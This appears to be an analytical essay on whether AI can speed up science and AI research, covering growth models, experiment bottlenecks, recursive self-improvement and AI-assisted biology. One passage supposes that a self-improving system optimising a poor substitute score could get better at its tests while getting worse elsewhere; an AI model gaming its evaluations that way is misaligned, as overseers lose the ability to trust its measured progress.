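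Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to American data, with results they describe as preliminary. They find that, on individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people, so most of the gain from automation has come from giving work to machines that keep improving. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper as forecasting that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable after 2100. But according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), economic growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will come sooner than they allow. People who accept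 weak links can therefore still disagree widely about growth, depending on how soon they think AI will take over the remaining tasks.

Measuring the elasticity would help, but attempts so far have not settled much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 between computing power and scientists in its main model, an assumption it acknowledges is important. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies, where experiments consist mostly of running code on expensive chips. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should buy much more computing power per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages. They tested this with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

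The estimated elasticity depended on how the second input was measured. Measuring it as raw computing power gave 2.58, which would mean that thinking replaces computing very easily. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace those experiments at all.

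The data aren't good enough to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for each company's research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially shaky. Even with a perfect figure for AI companies, we would know little about how far thinking can replace experiments that use mice or electron microscopes.

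### Getting more out of each experiment

The usual reply to these limits is that abundant cognitive labour would change how researchers experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results.

Good design could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 equally likely explanations for some effect, and exactly one is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough. No amount of intelligence could reliably do it in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. In practice the reduction might be much smaller, since measurements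 are noisy and an experiment that splits the explanations in half may not exist. The right explanation may also be missing from the list.

An instrument that records thousands of measurements at once lets one experiment yield much more than a single yes-or-no answer. Part of the gain from greater intelligence therefore comes from inventing better instruments, which someone then has to build and test.

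Old data could also yield more than people have found in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use Einstein's general theory of relativity as an example of progress from thought rather than from collecting data. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years, and a better thinker might have explained it sooner. But it took new observations, made during the solar eclipse of 1919, to convince many scientists that the theory was right.

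The amount left to find this way must vary a great deal between fields. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where researchers have few anomalies to work from. They also find that AI is currently better at helping with design than at coming up with questions. Reanalysis also cannot supply measurements that nobody made, such as what patients ate in a medical study that never recorded their diets.

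Simulation could help more, because it could replace experiments altogether. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect high-quality simulations to replace many physical tests in synthetic biology, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences. They cite early examples but don't estimate what share of experiments simulation could replace.

A simulation works out the consequences of the rules it is given. Like the mental trials in Vinge's argument, its accuracy depends on the underlying model. If the rules are wrong or incomplete, more computing power only works out their consequences more precisely. Even when the rules are right, chaos limits how far ahead a simulation can predict some systems.

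A model can also learn its rules from data. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins much better than physics-based models did after decades of work. It learned from a large collection of protein shapes that experimenters had worked out over those same decades. AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can spare researchers many experiments in fields where many have already been done, but weaker evidence for other fields.

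### More experiments at once

Researchers can also save time by using more equipment to run experiments in parallel. Suppose each experiment in a series has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Doing three rounds in sequence takes three experiments. Starting every experiment that might be needed on the first day takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 experiments, but finishes in a third of the time. For a series of ten rounds, starting everything at once would take 29,524 experiments. Parallel work can therefore remove a few rounds of waiting with a manageable number of extra experiments, but the number soon becomes impractical. This approach also fails when a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a purified chemical or a second generation of mice.

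Automated laboratories could make large numbers of experiments cheaper. In a fully automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots prepare the samples and load the instrument, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time technician works about 40 of them, so a robot that never stopped could make about four times as many ten-minute measurements with the same instrument. If a culture has to grow for a week, the robot would get a result no faster than the technician, but it might be able to look after hundreds of cultures at once.

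Robots would first have to become good enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in early 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. Until that changes, they suggest, people could move into running experiments under AI direction. Those workers would need the kind of unwritten skill that Zeiss depends on. Smith thinks AI could help by using cameras, recording gloves and sensors to learn what skilled workers do, and then suggesting small improvements. If that works, it would remove a less visible obstacle to building many more laboratories.

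The number of laboratories could also grow. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double in size within weeks in an economy with plenty of robot labour. A cell-biology laboratory is much harder to copy than a solar panel, and Binder's result depends on the robots already existing. But rapid growth in physical inputs would raise the limits on research more than any gain in intelligence could.

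MacAskill and Moorhouse also rely on fast fields to raise average progress while others lag, but Baumol's cost disease makes that harder. If productivity grows by 20 per cent a year in half the economy and by 1 per cent in the other half, the average is 10.5 per cent. If the fast half then becomes so cheap that it shrinks to a tenth of spending, the average falls to 2.9 per cent, even though productivity in each part is still growing at the same rate.

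### Does intelligence itself have diminishing returns?

All of these replies assume that AI can think much better than people, or at least that much better thinking would be useful. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, has questioned this in posts that Noahpinion quotes. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where at some point further polishing hardly matters. He accepts that individual people fall short of the bound and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools such as notes and computers.

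The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much of the error in predicting events such as elections comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the best achievable accuracy. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better, though they accept that it has far surpassed people in chess, where the rules are complete and luck plays no part.

Chollet's objection matters most for the hope of learning far more from each experiment. If good scientists already extract nearly all the information in a result, a superintelligence would need almost as many experiments as they do. The example with 1,000 explanations shows that such a limit exists for any given question. It doesn't show that scientists are near it, and Chollet offers an analogy rather than a measurement. Even if one expert were near the limit on a narrow question, choosing well among thousands of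 possible experiments requires knowledge of several fields, which few people have.

Smith, who raised a similar possibility a year before Chollet, answers that AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much smarter than the smartest people. Companies can make more copies of it by building more data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. This answer is sound but incomplete, because the limits on what more thinking can achieve with a fixed stock of equipment still apply.

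He also suggests that some parts of nature follow what he calls cloud laws, regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine could still use. His example is language, which linguists never captured in simple rules but which AI systems now write fluently. If turbulent air or hot plasma is similar, AI might control it without anyone having a theory of how it works, and scientists would be much further from the limit than Chollet supposes. But language was unusually favourable because people had already written down an enormous amount of it for other purposes. For plasma, somebody would first have to run the machines and collect the measurements.

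## Information technology, where the acceleration would start

A programmer with an idea for a faster way to sort a list can write and test it within minutes. Much of computing research happens entirely on computers, so an AI system can propose an experiment, run it and often check the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

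Computing research can also improve the AI systems that do the research. A new cancer drug does very little to speed up cancer research, but a more efficient AI algorithm lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they can look for the next improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe other feedback loops of this kind. AI systems can produce training data for their successors, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Groups of AI systems could also save resources by specialising in different tasks and use the savings to grow. Today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel, though, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether specialisation will ever matter much.

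### How long each loop takes

The speed of the loop depends on what the AI is improving. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time". It can be a few seconds when an AI system rewrites its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It is months when the AI improves pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. It could be decades when the AI develops a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips.

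The shortest loops probably produce the least improvement. Ord expects a system that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model to run out of improvements soon.

Developing better algorithms takes chips and electricity for testing, but no new kind of equipment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. AI has begun to help improve algorithms. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests pick out the best ones. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

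AlphaEvolve has also improved circuits for production chips. Engineers can test much of a chip design in simulation, so AI could speed up design considerably. But making the chips then takes months, and they add no computing power until they are installed in a data centre.

Chip manufacturing is even slower to improve. A new process requires physical experiments with materials and machines, including mirrors like those Zeiss makes, and a new factory takes years to build. Computing research at this stage has most of the problems of any other laboratory science.

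Ord describes a simple model from 1985 in which Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, left out these delays. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on them takes over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. In the model, computers become infinitely fast after four years. This would require factories to speed up as much as the researchers.

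### When the software loop sustains itself

Most recent work is therefore about whether software alone could keep the loop going. If AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement is also harder to find, so whether the loop continues depends on which effect is larger.

Whether software progress speeds up on its own depends on how many times software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress speeds up. If it doubles exactly once, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. If it doubles less than once, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

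The idea production function that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for all technology gives the same test. With the chips fixed, research effort S rises in proportion to software efficiency A, so the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = α · A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of research input produces λ/β doublings of software performance, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. The table assumes that λ is 0.75 and that the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling of research input then produces 1.5 doublings of performance in the accelerating case, where β is 0.5, but only 0.75 in the fizzling case, where β is 1.

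| Doubling of software efficiency | Accelerating case | Fizzling case |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5 months | 7 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months |
| Tenth | 1.3 months | 29 months |
| All ten together | 2.6 years | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Algorithmic efficiency has recently been tripling each year while the numbers of researchers and chips have grown. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years. In the fizzling case, fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would take about twice as long.

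Chips would easily pass the test. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply about five doublings of chip density for each doubling of research effort, but manufacturers still have to produce each new generation. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about one, which is on the boundary, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both been roughly tripling each year. Ord warns that small differences near the boundary completely change the outcome, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

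If the table's accelerating case continued without limit, software would become infinitely efficient in a little over three years. Ord argues that this result comes from treating the feedback as instantaneous. In that case, the twentieth doubling would take about a week, less time than companies need to train a large model. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate for a period, then continue exponentially at a steady rate much faster than today's, then plateau. He adds that even a constant tenfold speedup would produce ten years of AI progress each year.

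*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for a self-sustaining loop as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing the number. AI could therefore improve very quickly while still far from a self-sustaining loop.

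### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research have to share chips with the experiments they run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it may not let it run more experiments at the scale of its largest models.

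This could turn the accelerating case into a fizzling one. Suppose thinking and large experiments contribute equally to research effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and the number of large experiments stays fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort only 1.4-fold, which halves the return from 1.5 doublings to 0.75. With an elasticity below 1, the return would keep falling as the number of researchers grew. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

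Better software could also reduce the computing power that experiments need, because more efficient models take less to train. That helps most if lessons from small models apply to large ones. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work in which pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this pattern holds, AI could invent excellent algorithms that bring little benefit until the company has more chips. The pattern might not hold, though. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit huge models because their employers kept building bigger ones, and with a fixed stock of chips they might find different improvements.

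Acceleration could also stop because AI is good at only part of the job. Cunningham and colleagues imagine two algorithms that both have to run, with AI able to improve only one. If the two use equal computing power at first, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total computing power needed. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Either limit could produce what they call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows.

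### Is the loop already running?

AI clearly helps to build AI, but it may help far less than a self-sustaining loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems into a single score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, so the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

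Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period. Anthropic staff said in a later survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 per cent a point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it appears to be getting stronger.

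This conclusion could easily change with better data. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the same paper cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would meet it. However, the fourfold gain is probably too high. Technical workers in a broader survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, and even a twofold gain comes to only about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold on either estimate. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

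People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is a poor guide to today's productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

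Anthropic has since tried to measure AI's role in the work directly with its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and graded its AI research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads" the work, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

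Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary calls the index the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The index is good evidence that the division of labour has changed, but much weaker evidence about the speed of research. If AI did that 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rest has probably sped up too, because people now do most of it with AI, but the index doesn't measure by how much. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings.

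AI also appears to be taking on harder parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic has also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in an AI research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

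Writing code faster has exposed delays in reviewing it. Each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review everything that Claude writes. AI could also review the code, but the company would then have to trust it to catch its own mistakes.

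Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds too little evidence to forecast where automated AI research is heading, and notes that outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends yet. That is weak evidence, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential until shortly before it starts to flatten.

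### Mathematics and software

AI can advance quickly when its work is easy to check, as it is in mathematics. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to check hundreds of pages of reasoning.

Genewein and colleagues list recent results by AI systems, including a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a claim about the limits of quantum speedups. They are more cautious about other results, such as "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the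 others could contain errors. Mathematicians therefore can't yet rely on all the manuscripts, and the total doesn't show how many of them matter.

Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted project that translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in less than two weeks. They also cite nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, along with draft repairs. A translation is unusually easy to check because the new program should do exactly what the old one did. Choices about what new software people need are much harder to test automatically.

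These results also bear on the labour premise, because they show that a field can produce far more once AI does the thinking, provided that a computer can check the answer.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people have accepted the idea of sustained self-improvement on far too little evidence. Growth that keeps accelerating until machines vastly exceed people in intelligence would be extraordinary, and most fast-growing processes slow down when they reach some limit. Thorstad points out that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Over several decades, exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear improvement in areas such as chess.

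The first point is right but doesn't settle the question, because research can get harder while the number of researchers grows even faster. The outcome depends on the ratio between the two. Chip research has also become much harder, but chips would comfortably pass the test for a self-sustaining loop if new ones could be made as soon as they were designed. For AI software, the ratio seems to be close to the boundary.

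The argument from chess depends on how people measure improvement. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously right for predicting what a better AI system could do in research. This weakens Thorstad's evidence for slow growth, but it equally weakens any claim of fast growth that relies on a particular score.

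Thorstad's strongest point is about bottlenecks, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop a software loop. The usual reply is that he is arguing against growth that continues until machines are far beyond human level, whereas ten doublings of software efficiency in under three years would matter a great deal even if progress then stopped. Anyone who makes this reply gives up Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that can design better machines. Nobody has shown that the loop would continue for even ten doublings.

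### Other routes to superintelligence

AI could keep improving even if Thorstad is right about self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, one of which is recursive improvement. Companies could also continue to scale up computing power, models and data. Researchers could find a fundamentally different method, which is very hard to forecast. Or large numbers of AGI systems could work together as an organisation that is much more capable than any of its members. Progress along one route could help the others. For example, a company might use better algorithms to run a larger organisation of AI researchers.

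Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow progress, and say that nobody yet knows how serious each one is.

| Friction | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data runs out | Data from simulations, self-play and AI systems' own work |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI, greater efficiency and new infrastructure |
| Neural networks trained by current methods can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with the help of weaker AI |
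| Research gets harder | Better hypotheses and cheaper AI researchers |
| AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction, or large groups of AI systems |
| Nobody can reliably evaluate superhuman work | AI that helps to create tests and assists human judges |
| Societies deliberately slow AI down | Economic pressure and competition between countries |

Evaluation is an especially serious problem for a self-improving system. AlphaZero could be scored by whether it won each game, but there is no such score for whether an AI system has made its successor generally wiser. If the system optimises a poor substitute, later generations could get better at the test while getting worse at everything else. Genewein and colleagues consider this problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement.

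### How far computing can go

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the largest AI training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before electrical power and other physical constraints stopped that growth. At the recent rate of about 4.5-fold a year, that would take roughly six years. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve a further 1,000-fold over a similar period. If both happened, companies could train models with the equivalent of ten million times as much computing power.

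More chips won't automatically bring a proportional gain, because a chip does no useful work while it waits for data. Genewein and colleagues point out that thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange enormous amounts of data, and that the connections between chips, or between a processor and its memory, can become the bottleneck.

The laws of physics allow chips far more efficient than today's. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A chip that draws 700 watts and does a million billion calculations a second uses about 240 million times that much energy on each calculation. One calculation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still very large. For decades to come, computing is more likely to run short of factories and power stations than to reach this limit.

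### Better at AI research, or better at everything?

An intelligence explosion would matter less for medicine or materials if it produced systems that excelled mainly at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The software loop can accelerate even if only the narrow abilities improve. The researchers think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that it would bring rapid gains in software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry while messier subjects lagged.

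Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the way companies train AI. Much recent progress has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can verify. On tasks without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power.

The gains could spread, however. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover how models could learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. A biologist's AI assistant with that ability could improve with each laboratory experiment, although it would still need the experiments.

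## Biotechnology and the pace of living systems

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes, while human cells in a dish often need about a day. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a treatment makes them live longer takes years. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a biologist would have to wait just as long, unless it found something quicker to measure.

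### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei knows this and still predicts that powerful AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects medicine in that time to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to produce this list.

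His own figures make the cancer forecast look too high. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years.

The lifespan forecast has a different problem, which Amodei mentions in a footnote. Scientists might find a way to double the human lifespan within the decade and not know it, because nobody would have lived long enough to show that it worked. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would let a trial measure a treatment's effect in months. But researchers would first have to show that people whose markers improve do live longer.

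Amodei's argument for a tenfold speedup starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as better microscopes, cheap DNA sequencing and the gene editor CRISPR. He thinks more talent would produce such discoveries faster, because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. He also notes that many came from small projects that nobody expected much of, and that many could have come years earlier.

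CRISPR is his main example. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Some of the delay was avoidable. In 2005 researchers reported that stretches of DNA in CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses, a strong hint about what it was for. They found the matches by comparing sequences on a computer, which AI could do very quickly, but in 1990 there were far fewer virus sequences to compare. Biologists also had to show by experiment that bacteria use CRISPR to resist viruses, which they did in 2007. Cleverer biologists might have saved a decade, but probably not all 25 years.

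Even if the big discoveries came ten times as fast, biology as a whole might speed up less. Suppose these discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, biology advances 5.5 times as fast. If every advance requires developing a new tool and then putting it to use, and the two steps used to take equally long, biology advances only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei expects a nearly tenfold speedup because he thinks the rest of biology mostly follows from the big discoveries, and because he expects AI to do the follow-up work too.

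Amodei therefore objects to treating AI as a way of analysing data. Many biologists doubt that AI can help much when the data are poor, and he answers that they should picture it as a biologist. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or tell people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, and invent new methods of measurement. If the data were poor, it could obtain better data. This answers the objection well, but collecting the data would still take time, which is why he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year.

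Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay, one commenter complains that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best people for the whole 5 to 10 years. Amodei expects AI to keep improving but thinks the improvement will matter less and less as experiments become the limit on progress.

### From predicting proteins to designing them

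AlphaFold is the best-known success of AI in biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, achieved by a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

Knowing a protein's shape leaves many questions open. Proteins move, and some have parts with no fixed shape. Researchers can't tell from a predicted shape everything a protein does in a cell, or whether blocking it would help a patient. Alzheimer's researchers have studied the protein fragment beta-amyloid for decades and still disagree about its role in the disease.

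AI can also design proteins that don't exist in nature. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which Claude models designed small proteins to stick to particular target proteins, as many medicines do. The models chose where to attach, ran specialised design programs and selected the final candidates, with almost no human help. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (about 27 per cent) stuck to their targets. The usual rate is 10 to 15 per cent. The models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, but none of their designs stuck to the other, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to.

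The test was fair in some respects, because the outside companies did the measuring and Anthropic published the data. But many of the targets were standard ones that other groups had studied thoroughly. Anthropic also points out that such proteins aren't a standard type of drug, and that finding one that binds to its target is only the first step towards making a drug.

The design sessions took one or two days, whereas a specialist would have needed weeks or months for each target. Laboratory testing still took weeks. If design used to take six weeks and testing three, cutting design to two days shortens the cycle from nine weeks to a little over three. Designing even faster would then save at most two more days per cycle, though a higher success rate could reduce the number of cycles.

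Researchers have also begun to design whole genomes. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. These genomes have only about 5,000 letters, compared with 4.6 million for *E. coli*, and the designs used a known virus as a template. Designing a bacterium would be an enormous step beyond this.

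### AI in the laboratory

An AI that works as a biologist, as Amodei pictures it, must choose experiments, learn from the results and choose again. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, by Singh, Lane and colleagues, describes a system they built to do this for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. In each round, AI chooses which variants of an enzyme to try, and robots make and test them. CABBI (2025), a bioenergy research centre, reports that four rounds over four weeks made one enzyme 26 times as active, and that another became 16 times as active, with a 90-fold stronger preference for the desired starting material.

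The system needed fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme. A protein made of 300 amino acids, each of which could be any of 20 types, has 5,700 variants with one change and about 16 million with two, so AI that chooses well which variants to test can avoid a huge number of experiments. Each round still took a week. The method also needs a numerical score that shows whether a variant is better. Enzyme activity can be measured within hours, but there is no equally quick score for whether a treatment prevents dementia.

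Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a larger project, in which an OpenAI model designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. OpenAI reported that the model tested about 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by 40 per cent. Each round tested about 6,000 mixtures, so most of the project's information came from experiments run in parallel. Reactions outside cells suit this approach because they are small and quick, whereas experiments on thousands of mice would be much harder to run this way.

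AI could also save time on routine work. Goldman reports in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) that Anthropic is betting on AI for the less glamorous parts of research. In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude took 23 minutes to process measurements that chemists use to check what they have made, a modest saving over the up to an hour an expert would have needed. But the contract laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, partly because its staff analyse samples one at a time and other jobs come up. Much of the delay in a laboratory may be this kind of waiting, which AI could remove without any new insight into biology.

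AI may be less helpful to people who lack practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but those differences weren't statistically significant either.

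Those percentages amount to only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on finishing the sequence. It also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that good written advice will turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

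In September 2026 Anthropic announced a possible early example of the field-opening discoveries Amodei has in mind. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an unusual arrangement of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, in which a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, sits beside a long series of repeats. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as a series of repeats too.

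About 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months to do this. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly forty times as many as an expert works in three months. If running the agents is cheap, the shorter wait matters more for biology than the extra hours.

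Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the odd repeats. An ordinary search program could have missed them because it looks only for features somebody specified in advance.

The leader of a University of Copenhagen group says that his team had worked on the same system for four years and had shared its unpublished research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matches that work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic maintains that Claude made the discovery independently.

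The session records show how the agent came to the repeats on that occasion, but they can't rule out that something Claude had learned earlier may have made it more likely to notice them, and outsiders can't check. The dispute matters for deciding who deserves credit and for judging how much Claude can do alone. It matters less for judging how fast AI can search, because the search went through an enormous amount of DNA in a day, even if it began with a hint. But if people had already found the system, then AI didn't find something that human biologists would have missed.

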